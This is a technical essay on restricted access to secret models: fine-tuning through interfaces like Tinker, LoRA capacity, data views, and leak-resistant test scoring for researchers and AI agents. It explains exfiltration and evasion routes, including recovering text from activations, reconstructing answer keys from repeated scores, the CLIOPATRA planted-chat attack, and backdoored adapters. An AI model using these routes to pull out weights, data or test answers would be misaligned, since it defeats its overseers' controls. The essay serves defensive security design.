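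A fluent description of an activation may be wrong, and a researcher who sees only the description can't easily tell. Suppose the description is that the model suspects it is being tested. The researcher could check this by asking the host to train a probe on prompts from real and obviously artificial situations, or to remove the corresponding direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A grant of access to text descriptions is therefore much more useful if it includes a few numerical tests, which add very little data.

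### What confidential computing adds

All these designs assume that the machine runs the approved program and that nobody can read its memory from outside. Confidential computing is meant to enforce both with hardware. In a process called attestation, a suitable chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded at startup and signs it with a key built into the hardware. A separate server checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with an approved list and only then releases the key that decrypts the weights. The chip blocks the host computer from its memory before it decrypts anything, and encrypts the results before it restores the host's access.

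This would protect the weights from an administrator of the host computer, or from an intruder who has taken it over. Current hardware doesn't yet provide everything Thiergart and colleagues want. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, so the chip can't enforce them alone. Commercial products also generally aren't designed to resist physical attacks. Companies have to raise such gaps with chipmakers years in advance, because they must build the features into the silicon.

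Even a well-isolated chip can leak confidential data if the host controls the order of its work. A compromised host might run several approved operations in a sequence that sends the data out, although none of them would do so alone. In one possible remedy, from a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's firmware checks the whole sequence. Another merges the operations into a single program that engineers have checked as a unit, so the host can't rearrange them. Both remedies suit work that repeats the same steps, such as answering users' prompts. Interpretability research is probably the hardest case, because researchers keep changing the steps.

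Attestation also proves only which program is running, not that it is safe. If the approved program is a Python interpreter, its fingerprint is the same whether the researcher's script trains a probe or copies the weights. The fingerprint could cover the script too, but then someone would have to approve every new version. With fixed operations, a single approval covers all the code that can run, and researchers can change their prompts and labels without further approval.

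## Fine-tuning through a restricted interface

Fine-tuning also works well with a fixed set of operations because it repeats the same cycle thousands of times. In each cycle, the software runs examples through the model, computes gradients and adjusts some of the weights.

The unit of access determines how much of the training cycle the researcher controls. With a complete training job, the researcher submits a dataset and a few settings, and the provider runs its own algorithm. With a low-level interface, the researcher can call each step of the cycle separately and combine the steps into an algorithm. With a script, the researcher can load the weights into memory and do anything with them.

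OpenAI's public fine-tuning service sells finished jobs. Customers can create, pause, resume and cancel a job and list its events, according to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference page. Of the three units, a finished job is the easiest to control but the least flexible.

OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job. On July 2, it cut off those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027, and their trained models will run until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI can set separate end dates for training and use because it hosts the trained models.

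### Tinker, call by call

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* is a low-level interface to open models. The researcher writes a short program that runs on a computer without a GPU, and Thinking Machines does the heavy computation on its own machines. The table lists the main calls, most of them from Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient* reference page.

| Call | What the server does | What the researcher gets |
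|---|---|---|
| `create_lora_training_client` | Attaches a new adapter to a base model | Control of one training run |
| `forward_backward` | Runs examples through the model, computes the loss and stores the gradients | The loss and the log-probability of each target token |
| `optim_step` | Uses the stored gradients to change the adapter | Confirmation |
| `sample` | Generates text with the current or a saved adapter | The text |
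| `save_state` | Saves the adapter and the optimiser's state, so that training can resume | A storage path |
| `save_weights_for_sampler` | Saves the adapter alone | A storage path |
| `save_weights_external` | Saves the adapter in a standard format | A storage path for downloading |

In the first call, the researcher chooses the adapter's size, the optimiser and which parts of the model to adapt. The description of `forward_backward` lists gradients among its results, but the standard losses in Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* (late 2025) return only log-probabilities and a total. A company that copies the design should keep gradients on the server, since they can reveal activations and weights.

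Supervised training needs only two of these calls. The researcher sends a prompt with the desired answer, and the server computes

L = −Σ wₜ log p(xₜ)

where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gives to the correct token at position t. The weight wₜ is 1 for tokens in the answer and 0 for tokens in the prompt. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss for that token is 1.61. A call to `optim_step` then changes the adapter to make "Paris" more likely, and the program moves on to the next batch.

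Reinforcement learning adds sampling. Suppose the researcher wants the model to get better at mathematics. The program asks for four answers to the same problem and checks them on the researcher's own computer. If only one is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting the average gives each answer an advantage, A, of 0.75 for the right answer and −0.25 for each wrong one. The program sends the answers and advantages back through `forward_backward`, which works to increase

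Σ (pₜ / qₜ) A

Here qₜ is the probability the token had when the model wrote it, and pₜ is its probability now. Training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The ratio corrects for any difference between the model that wrote the answers and the one being trained. After `optim_step`, the program samples from the updated model and repeats the process.

The server receives the advantages but not the rules that produced them, so a company that wants to know what a job rewards has to ask for the scoring program or run the scoring itself.

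### Custom losses

Researchers who invent training methods often need a loss that the provider has not built in. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how they can use one without sending any code to the server. The server first returns ℓₜ, the log-probability of each target token. The researcher's computer calculates the loss, L, and how much it would change with each log-probability:

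gₜ = ∂L/∂ℓₜ

It sends these numbers back, and the server trains on Σ gₜℓₜ, treating every gₜ as a constant. By the chain rule, this sum has the same gradient with respect to the adapter as the original loss. In one published example, the loss covers only the four answer letters of a multiple-choice question, not the rest of the vocabulary.

This is a good design for protecting weights because the loss depends on the model only through its log-probabilities. A researcher cannot set the loss to the sum of the squared weights and read the weights off the gradient. It requires an extra pass through the model, which increases computation by a factor of 1.5 and running time by a factor of up to three.

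An experimental feature avoids the delay by running the researcher's loss function on the server. According to Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient*, the software first traces the function to see which operations it uses. It rejects any function that uses libraries other than PyTorch and Python's basic mathematics module, changes its operations depending on the values it receives, or brings in outside tensors. This limits researchers to a small language whose inputs are log-probabilities and their own data.

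In November 2026, Tinker still trained only adapters, on models with between one billion and more than a trillion weights. Thinking Machines' *What's new* lists the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro as the largest. Tinker also added an optimiser, Dimuon, and an experimental loss, StableReinforce, for reinforcement-learning runs in which the model that writes the answers drifts from the one being trained.

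### What LoRA trains

Tinker's adapters use LoRA, whose two thin matrices, B and A, change a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B is d_out × r and A is r × d_in. The rank, r, sets the size of the adapter, and α is a constant that scales its effect. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing at first.

Full fine-tuning of an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix adjusts about 67.1 million numbers. A rank-16 adapter adjusts 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) = 262,144, or 0.39% as many, but its update, BA, can change the matrix's output in at most 16 independent directions.

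Whether this is enough depends on how much the model has to learn. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, searching for the best learning rate for each. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning, because a right-or-wrong reward provides at most about one bit of information per answer. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each provides at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has three million weights.

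Thinking Machines sells LoRA training, so it matters that others have found much the same. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* reports a 500-step run with a different model, SmolLM3, in which LoRA's average reward followed that of full fine-tuning. In *SRPO* (2026), which tests a different training method, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of the full fine-tuning score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam (roughly 71.7% against 73.3%, a difference of about half a question out of 30). The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work on LLaMA-7B in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

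Supervised training provides far more information, because the model learns from every token of the answer. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but learned less efficiently once a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. Its *LoRA Primer* gives a rough rule that an adapter should have at least as many weights as the answers have tokens. A rank-32 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 88 million weights, so by this rule it could handle about 88 million answer tokens.

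Other results are less favourable. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 performed worse than full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B, in both continued pre-training and instruction tuning. Rank 256 closed the gap for instruction tuning only. The paper also describes a comparison on more than 100 tasks with a smaller model, T5-base, where LoRA scored 1.96 points lower on average.

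Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the adapters. Many early studies adapted only the attention matrices, which Thinking Machines found to work worse than adapting the feed-forward networks, even with the same number of trained weights. LoRA also needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning does, so comparisons that use the same rate for both understate how well LoRA works. Everyone agrees that LoRA falls behind on very large datasets, which neither explanation accounts for. It can also fall behind with large batches, and a higher rank doesn't help.

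*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured capacity directly by training adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens. Each token was chosen from 2,048 possibilities, so a sequence contained exactly 704 bits, and the model could predict it better than chance only by memorizing it. On a model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per trained weight, a rank-16 adapter 3.40, and a rank-1 adapter 2.39. An attention-only adapter stored 2.03, about a third less than a feed-forward adapter of almost the same size. Rank-1 adapters on much larger Qwen2.5 models stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trained weight and were still improving when training stopped.

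An adapter-only interface is good enough for most reinforcement learning and for supervised training on modest datasets.

### What leaves the system

| Design | What the researcher sends | What can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Finished job | Examples and settings | Job status and events; answers from the trained model |
| Low-level interface | Examples, target tokens, and advantages or loss gradients | Losses, log-probabilities and answers; the adapter, if the company allows downloads |
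| Script | Any code | Anything the machine can send, including the base weights |

Log-probabilities are the least obvious leak from a low-level interface. The researcher chooses the target tokens, so repeating prompts with different targets would eventually give them the full probabilities that Carlini and colleagues' attack on the output matrix requires. A company can withhold log-probabilities from researchers who use only the built-in supervised loss. For researchers who need custom losses, it can run those losses on the server.

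The adapter is the largest artifact likely to leave the restricted environment. Although it doesn't work without the base model, it reveals that model's design. The file contains a pair of matrices, A and B, for each matrix the adapter modifies, and their dimensions give the dimensions of that matrix. Anyone who opens an adapter that covers the whole model can therefore learn the number of layers, the width of the residual stream and the size of the feed-forward networks.

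It is an open question whether adapters also reveal the base weights. An adapter's parameters must depend on those weights to some extent, because the gradients used to train it passed through the base model. But no published study appears to have tested whether someone could reconstruct the weights from adapters alone. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) asks whether adapters can encode "essential information from the pretrained model itself", but it addresses privacy attacks and hidden behaviours rather than weight theft.

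An adapter's size limits how much of the model it can carry. At equal precision, a rank-16 adapter for the example matrix holds 1/256 as much data as the matrix, so a thief would need at least 256 adapters to carry the whole matrix, or 16 if a 16-fold compressed copy were good enough. The true number is probably far higher, because the thief would also have to make training write the weights into the adapter. An adapter saved after one or two steps deserves more suspicion than a finished one, because it is little more than a record of a gradient. A company could refuse to export such early adapters while hardly hindering research.

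Exporting a merged model releases a full set of weights, because merging adds BA to W. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) presents an attack that recovers the base model's original weights from several such models, all fine-tuned from it with LoRA. A thief might not bother with the attack, since each merged model already works on its own. A company with a secret base model should therefore export adapters only as separate files.

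### Who keeps the adapter

An adapter may contain its training data. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in some training records and trained the same adapter in two ways. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, stored none, because the model almost never guessed a secret and so never received a reward for it. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) found that even without planted secrets, a simple classifier could identify the subject area of the training data from the adapter, although the adapter's weights were a weaker clue than the text and activations it produced.

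An adapter produced by supervised training on confidential records therefore needs the same protection as the records. The case for this protection is weaker for adapters produced by reinforcement learning, at least when the secrets appear only in answers that the model is unlikely to produce.

Tinker's storage rules suit customers who own their adapters. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* explains that a checkpoint stays in storage until the customer deletes it, unless the customer sets an expiry date. The date can be from one hour to ten years away, and the owner of the run can remove the date with a command in Thinking Machines' *tinker checkpoint*. The owner can also publish a checkpoint to other users, upload it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face or download it. Copies within Tinker have their own expiry dates, so a copy can outlast the original.

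These expiry dates help customers control storage costs but would be worthless as a security measure. A company that uses the same design internally would have to set the expiry date itself, apply it to every copy, and remove the commands for publishing and downloading. Tinker can already encrypt an exported adapter for up to ten keys chosen by the customer. If the company chose the key instead, a researcher could submit an adapter for release but not open it before a reviewer had tested it.

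The reviewer should test the adapter's behaviour and not rely on its weights. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of the weight changes in 48 adapters with a planted hidden behaviour and 48 clean ones. The model flagged none of the adapters. When given a comparison of outputs before and after training, it caught 41 of the 48 adapters with a hidden behaviour and wrongly flagged one clean adapter. The test covered only one summary format and only attention adapters, so a better summary might improve detection.

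Expiry restricts the use of a downloaded adapter more than that of a downloaded model, because an adapter needs its base model to run. If the base model is secret and the company refuses to load adapters from outside, the adapter becomes unusable when the grant ends. It becomes usable again if the base model leaks.

### The case for training interfaces

Buck Shlegeris argued that AI companies should use such interfaces internally because they remove the main dangers of the usual fine-tuning script. A researcher using an interface like Tinker runs no code on the machines that hold the weights, and the company can record every request. Shlegeris applied the argument equally to human researchers and AI agents.

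It also depends on whether researchers would accept the change. Earlier services offered ready-made training jobs, which Shlegeris considered too inflexible for research. Tinker seemed flexible enough that researchers might choose it even if they could have the weights themselves, much as they had willingly moved to shared servers for running models. Shlegeris's organisation, Redwood Research, had early access to Tinker in return for bug reports and the use of its name in the launch announcement. The security argument doesn't depend on Tinker's quality, though, and other software now offers the same interface. For example, TuFT, described in AgentScope's *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)*, accepts Tinker's calls but runs on an organisation's own GPUs.

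The interface does not stop users from misusing the training itself. Harmful training can be hard to recognise from the submitted data, so a company still has to test and monitor the trained models.

Network delay is a valid objection, but good programming removes much of the delay. As Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains, a group of machines trains many users' adapters together in fixed cycles. A program that waits for its gradients before it requests the optimiser step uses three cycles per training step, while one that sends both requests at once uses one. Thinking Machines' *Async and Futures*, from 2025, puts a cycle at about ten seconds. At that rate, 2,000 steps would take about 17 hours with the first program and under six with the second. Even an experiment that needs little computation still has to wait for the full cycle.

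Reinforcement learning is harder to speed up this way, because each batch of answers should come from the newly updated model. A program can sample ahead from a slightly older version, but this widens the gap between p and q and can make training unstable.

Fine-tuning through the interface takes about as much computation as full fine-tuning, or less. For an N × N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back to the input, and N² to compute the matrix's own gradient. LoRA skips the matrix's own gradient and adds 6Nr for a rank-r adapter. For the example matrix at rank 16, LoRA takes 67% of the computation of full fine-tuning. A custom loss raises this by half, to about the same as full fine-tuning. Sharing one copy of the base model among many users brings further savings, especially when each user trains on small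 batches.

A company that trains with very large batches on thousands of GPUs may still lose efficiency by using a restricted interface, and its engineers cannot rewrite the training code for a single experiment. If AI agents take over more of the research, companies may also put more effort into optimising training code for individual experiments, which would make a general-purpose interface slower by comparison.

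The interface is unsuitable for work on new architectures, because the researcher cannot change how the layers compute. It is also a poor fit for pre-training, which changes every weight and uses far more data than an adapter can absorb. This second limitation comes from LoRA, not from the calls. Together AI's *Client SDK Overview* describes a similar interface that can also train all of a model's weights, but each user then needs a separate copy of the model, and that copy is as sensitive as the original. For both kinds of work, small models with open access to the code are more practical.

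### A well-bounded training job

A grant of training access has to limit the job and specify what happens to the result. The invented grant below would let an AI agent fine-tune a secret model for one experiment.

| Part of the grant | Limit |
|---|---|
| Holder | One AI agent, for one task |
| Base model | One fixed version |
| Dataset | 20,000 approved examples, identified by a cryptographic fingerprint |
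| Method | Rank-16 adapter, built-in supervised loss |
| Steps | 2,000, with 32 examples in each |
| Compute | 100 GPU-hours, including sampling |
| Permitted outputs | The average loss every 50 steps, scores on two fixed tests, and 500 sampled answers |
| Adapter | Stays on the server; no copying, publishing or downloading |
| Deletion | The adapter, optimiser state and every intermediate checkpoint, 14 days after the last step |

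A machine can enforce every row. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the dataset. It changes if anyone alters a single example, so the server can confirm that it is training on the data the reviewer approved. The limit on steps allows about three passes through the dataset. Compute needs a separate limit because some steps use more than others, and sampling can use a lot of it without any training.

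With a low-level interface, the agent sends examples in every call, so the server has to check each batch against the approved list. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the examples during the job, so nobody can approve them beforehand. The grant can instead fix the prompts and the scoring program, and the server can refuse to train on any answer it did not generate itself. StableReinforce already does part of this. Its server records each sampled answer, and later training requests refer to the answer by number.

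The agent should not control when the adapter is deleted, and an extension should require a new grant. Deleting the adapter leaves the 500 answers, which the agent could use to train another model to behave similarly. Chen and colleagues' agent needed only about 2,400 examples to substantially change the behaviour of an early Claude checkpoint, so a limit in the hundreds is not too strict.

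## Data and test sets released for one experiment

An agent that fine-tunes a model on 20,000 approved examples doesn't have to read them, because the server can look them up and feed them to the model. Many other experiments require the agent to know something about the data, which may include users' conversations, medical records or the answers to a test that the company wants to reuse. A data view is the subset, summary or query interface that one experiment is allowed to use.

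Suppose a company stores ten million conversations with its model, and a researcher wants to know how often people ask for legal advice. The company could offer four kinds of view.

| Form | What the researcher gets |
|---|---|
| Subset | 5,000 conversations (rows), without the names and account numbers (columns) |
| Snapshot | The data as it stood on 1 June, which stays the same throughout the experiment |
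| Query interface | Counts and averages, such as the share of conversations about law |
| Code sent to the data | The results of the researcher's own program, after someone has checked them |

A company can combine these forms, for example by answering all queries from a snapshot. Snapshots make results repeatable and protect privacy. If a live count of people discussing bankruptcy rises from 212 on Monday to 213 on Tuesday, the researcher knows one person joined in between.

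A subset of the data is the simplest form of limited access to enforce but the hardest to withdraw, because the researcher has already read the conversations and may have copied them. Deleting the name column also doesn't remove what people wrote about themselves in the conversations.

### Checking what leaves

Health services have long dealt with this problem, and many use trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved researchers analyse sensitive data and take out only checked results. SATRE, the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments, is a British specification for building them. The University of Dundee announced the current version in July in *SATRE 2.0 sets new standard for secure data research collaboration* (2026).

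Under SATRE, users must not be able to copy data out through the clipboard. Exporting data requires a separate permission from the data's owners, and every output must go through a documented check. The specification also recommends holding only the data a project needs. According to its guidance, no operator can stop every leak, because a user could photograph the screen. An earlier version, in SATRE's *Computing technology and Information Security*, also requires operators to block outgoing internet connections by default and prevent connections between users on different projects.

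SATRE requires operators to have a written policy for outputs that nobody can check by hand, such as binary files and very large files of numbers, and it allows them to refuse to release such files at all. Activations, adapters and sparse autoencoders are files of this kind, so established practice favours keeping them inside the research environment.

OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on NHS patient records in England, runs researchers' code where the data is held. Researchers look at the results inside the secure environment, remove anything that might identify a patient, and explain each file in a release request. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), two checkers then mark each file as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy* allows only aggregated data, with small counts suppressed,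 and bars results that could identify individual doctors or practices. OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server* also limits file types, file sizes and the number of rows in a table.

The Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) reports that human checkers completed 49% of reviews within two days and 91% within seven. A year-long medical study can tolerate these delays, but they would hold up an AI agent as badly as signing a new program for every request. SATRE allows partly automated checks but describes full automation as unlikely to be appropriate.

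Checkers also have to compare each table with earlier ones. If one table shows 214 people with diabetes in a district and a later one shows 213 with diabetes who are under 95, neither number looks sensitive. Together, though, they show that only one person with diabetes in the district is 95 or older, and a neighbour could probably name that person. HBS (2026), the Honest Broker Service for health data in Northern Ireland, tells researchers to look for this kind of disclosure, called differencing, whenever an output contains more than one table.

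OpenSAFELY's *Updated disclosure control guidance* (2023) raised the threshold for suppressing small counts to 7 and added rounding. Rounded to the nearest five, 214 and 213 both become 215, which hides the difference. OpenSAFELY's *Updated output checking processes* says rounding has little effect on the interpretation of most results because the database covers so many patients. But 213 and 212 round to 215 and 210, so a researcher who can try many overlapping groups may find one where a single person changes the rounded count. The tables may also come from different researchers or institutions. DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here* says the main addition in the new version is rules for environments that work together. When environments work together, checkers have more earlier releases to consider.

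### Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot in spring 2026 in which three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, used a query interface to study conversations with Claude. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and the other teams' came from the Claude.ai chatbot.

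In the interface, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), Claude reads the conversations. A researcher writes a question, such as what type of guidance the person wants, and Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample. The software counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, it groups similar answers, and Claude writes a short description of each group. Groups with too few conversations or accounts are left out. The researchers receive the categories and the share of conversations in each, but not the conversations themselves.

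Anthropic staff also read every group description before release. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), they altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended groups in each study because those groups described how users had bypassed safeguards.

The teams could not check whether Claude had classified the conversations correctly. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved handing consequential work to the AI, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. To confirm this, someone would have to read a sample of the conversations and classify them independently. Anthropic acknowledges that wrong categories are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying text. Its own staff don't see the text either when they use the tool for research.

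A poorly worded question can produce a misleading result. If a question asks what went wrong in a conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will name a problem in every one. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had made the descriptions misleading. Anthropic's own researchers reword their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams couldn't do this on real data because each new set of results would have needed a privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories on Claude's data.

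When Anthropic first tested the tool, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. That test covered only the topics of conversations, so the published figure doesn't show how accurate the tool was for the Oxford team, which was studying people's feelings and Claude's behaviour. METR did a partial check of its own, comparing Claude's estimates of how long tasks would take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and the two correlated. Teams without such outside data could perhaps ask some users to donate their conversations and compare Claude's answers with the text.

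The privacy protections have had more testing. A group at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the results, and identified nobody, though the group linked one category to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially. It also notes that readers can sometimes work out a suppressed count by elimination. If 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person or group.

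The Imperial audit considered an outsider who works only from published results. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) consider one who also plants conversations in the data. They built a local copy of the tool and mixed invented medical chats with real ones from WildChat. The planted chats resembled a target's chat closely enough for the software to group them together, and they also manipulated the model that wrote the group's description. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers extracted the target's disease in up to 65% of cases, and the answers they gave were almost never wrong. The success rate fell as the number of chats grew.

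Anthropic considers such an attack possible but thinks it would take far more effort than the reward justifies, since Anthropic publishes a study's dates only afterwards and random sampling would have to select the attacker's chats. Annamalai and colleagues reply that a dishonest research partner, or someone that partner knows, could learn the details in advance. Sampling supports Anthropic's view because, if a study includes one conversation in a thousand, any particular conversation has a 0.1% chance of being in it, however many chats an attacker plants. A study of a small group of users would be riskier, because the sample might include most of their conversations.

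### Hiding the text and releasing the activations

A company would not avoid these difficulties by hiding the text and releasing the activations the model computed from it. Researchers could then train any probe they liked without reading a private message, but the activations don't protect the text, even if they come only from the residual stream at one middle layer. Limiting access to that layer does protect the model's weights fairly well.

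The activation at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so someone who has the weights can recover a prompt from its activations one token at a time. They run the model on every token in the vocabulary, keep the one whose activation matches the first position, and then repeat this for each later position. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so recovering a ten-token prompt this way takes at most 500,000 short runs, while testing every possible ten-token prompt would take about 10⁴⁷.

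*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes a faster method that starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding and uses gradients to adjust it until the model produces the right activation. The method then tests the real tokens closest to that vector. Słowikowski and Majewski tried it on the last layer of GPT-2 small with ten-token prompts taken from web pages. On 100 prompts, the baseline recovered 73% exactly, and a slower setting that tested more candidates recovered 96%. In larger runs, the baseline recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts and the slower setting recovered 97.5% of 200. An existing program, SIPIT, recovered all 100 prompts in the first set and took less than a second per token.

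Most errors involved punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of". The method recovered names, digits and technical terms much more reliably, which are usually the words a company most wants to hide.

The problem also affects models larger than GPT-2 small and prompts longer than ten tokens. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. The recovered tokens scored 86.88 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tokens.

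They also ran an attack that, unlike that one, did not use the model's weights. They sent their own texts through the model, collected the activations, and trained a second model to turn activations back into text. On prompts of about 1,000 tokens, it scored 81.6. A researcher with two ordinary grants could do the same by training the second model on activations from their own prompts, then applying it to activations from private prompts. Dong and colleagues tested four defences, including rounding and added noise, and none stopped this attack without badly damaging the model's performance.

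Releasing gradients as well makes the leak worse. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, studied training in which a client runs the first layers of a model, sends the activations to a server and receives gradients in return. They split GPT-2 after the sixth of its twelve layers and used passages of 32 tokens. The attacker had 32 public passages to practise on and the publicly released weights of the first six layers, but not the client's fine-tuned weights.

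| | Activations alone | Activations and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens recovered | 94.20% | 97.38% |
| Passages recovered without any error | 13.71% | 37.77% |

The gradients help because the loss at each position depends on the next token. They raise accuracy per token by only about three percentage points, but one wrong token spoils a passage, so small gains add up over its length. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 94.2% per token would leave about 15% of 32-token passages without an error (0.942³²).

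How recovered text is counted also affects how good a defence looks. One defence mixed each activation with a decoy from earlier training data. The attacker recovered at most 1.5% of passages exactly, but 83 to 91% of tokens and about 95% of the numbers in the text. The defence also made the model noticeably worse at predicting new text.

A company should release activations and gradients only to researchers who are allowed to read the text they were computed from. For private text, the company can return probe scores or averages instead.

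### How test scores reveal the answers

A held-out test set contains questions that the researcher is not allowed to use for training. Even if the researcher never sees the correct answers, they can work them out from repeated scores. For example, a test might have four yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are yes, no, no, yes. Answering yes to all four gives a score of 2. Changing only the first answer to no lowers the score to 1, which shows that the correct first answer is yes. The researcher can find the other answers the same way.

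| Answers submitted | Score | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 | Two of the answers are yes |
| No, yes, yes, yes | 1 | The first answer is yes |
| Yes, no, yes, yes | 3 | The second answer is no |
| Yes, yes, no, yes | 3 | The third answer is no, so the fourth must be yes |

A test with 1,000 questions would take 1,000 submissions this way. Changing several answers at once is faster, but each score has only 1,001 possible values and so gives at most about ten bits of information. No method can therefore be sure of finding all 1,000 answers in fewer than about 100 submissions.

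An honest researcher can also make a test set unreliable by using its scores to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new examples. Their simulated analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set.

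Their remedy, the reusable holdout, reveals as little as possible about the test set. The researcher has the training data and submits a model. An algorithm called Thresholdout then does the following:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as four percentage points, it returns the training accuracy. The researcher could have computed that number anyway, and learns only that the test result is close to it.
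3. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with some random noise and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, so that a researcher can't locate the exact test score by submitting slightly different models. If a model scores 80% in training and 78% on the test, Thresholdout returns 80%. If the scores are 95% and 79%, it returns about 79% and uses up one unit of the budget. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment on random data with Thresholdout, the classifier no longer overfitted the test set. In a second experiment, in which 20 of the numbers did predict the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

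The mathematical guarantee allows a huge number of queries, as long as few of them count against the budget, but it requires a very large test set. For 1,000 queries, a budget of ten, an error of at most five points and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 69 million test examples. The experiment used 10,000, with settings weaker than the proof requires. The method also works best when the training and test examples come from the same source. Otherwise, training and test accuracy may differ for reasons unrelated to overfitting, which quickly uses up the budget.

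A second algorithm, SparseValidate, doesn't need a training set. The researcher asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model's accuracy is at least 80%, and the algorithm stops after a fixed number of yes answers. With 1,000 questions and a limit of five yes answers, the researcher can learn at most about 50 bits. That is a twentieth of the information in the answer key for a test with 1,000 yes-or-no items. The researcher doesn't get an exact score, which is a drawback when improvements are small.

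With research agents, it is important to count queries per test set rather than per user, because 100 agents that each receive ten scores can share them and have 1,000. The strictest policy is to give agents no access to the test set, as Chen and colleagues did with their hidden benchmarks. All these limits assume that agents can't read the answers in the grading code.

### Which views wear out

Time limits do little to restrict any of these views. A researcher could submit 1,000 sets of answers in an afternoon, so a grant should limit the number of responses the researcher receives as well as how long access lasts.

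| View | In one experiment | With repeated use |
|---|---|---|
| Readable subset | Reveals everything in it | The same rows reveal nothing more, but each new subset adds to what the researcher knows |
| Checked totals from one snapshot | Hold if the groups are large and checkers compare the tables | Wear out as more overlapping groups become available to subtract |
| Categories from a new random sample | Hold for privacy, but the researcher can't verify them | Wear out slowly if each study draws its own sample |
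| Activations or gradients from private text | Fail immediately | |
| Exact test scores | Hold for a model chosen without them | Wear out with every score that influences the next model |
| Thresholdout or SparseValidate | Hold within the budget | Last longer, until the budget runs out |

The simplest way to provide fresh data for an experiment is to draw a new sample. Each team in Anthropic's pilot had its own random sample, so subtracting one team's counts from another's would not single out a person. Anthropic says it would reassess this risk if it ran several studies on one sample or followed the same users over time. A test set is harder to replace because someone has to write new questions of the same difficulty. A company that wants comparable scores from year to year may have to keep some questions unused until it needs them.

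## Compute, checkpoints and experiment settings

A limit on test scores is no use if the researcher can edit the program that computes them. That program is part of the training infrastructure, the machines and software that run experiments. The infrastructure also includes the scheduler, which assigns jobs to machines, the checkpoint storage, the network and the systems that monitor for misbehaviour. A company can grant access to each part separately, but giving a researcher one account for all of them is easier.

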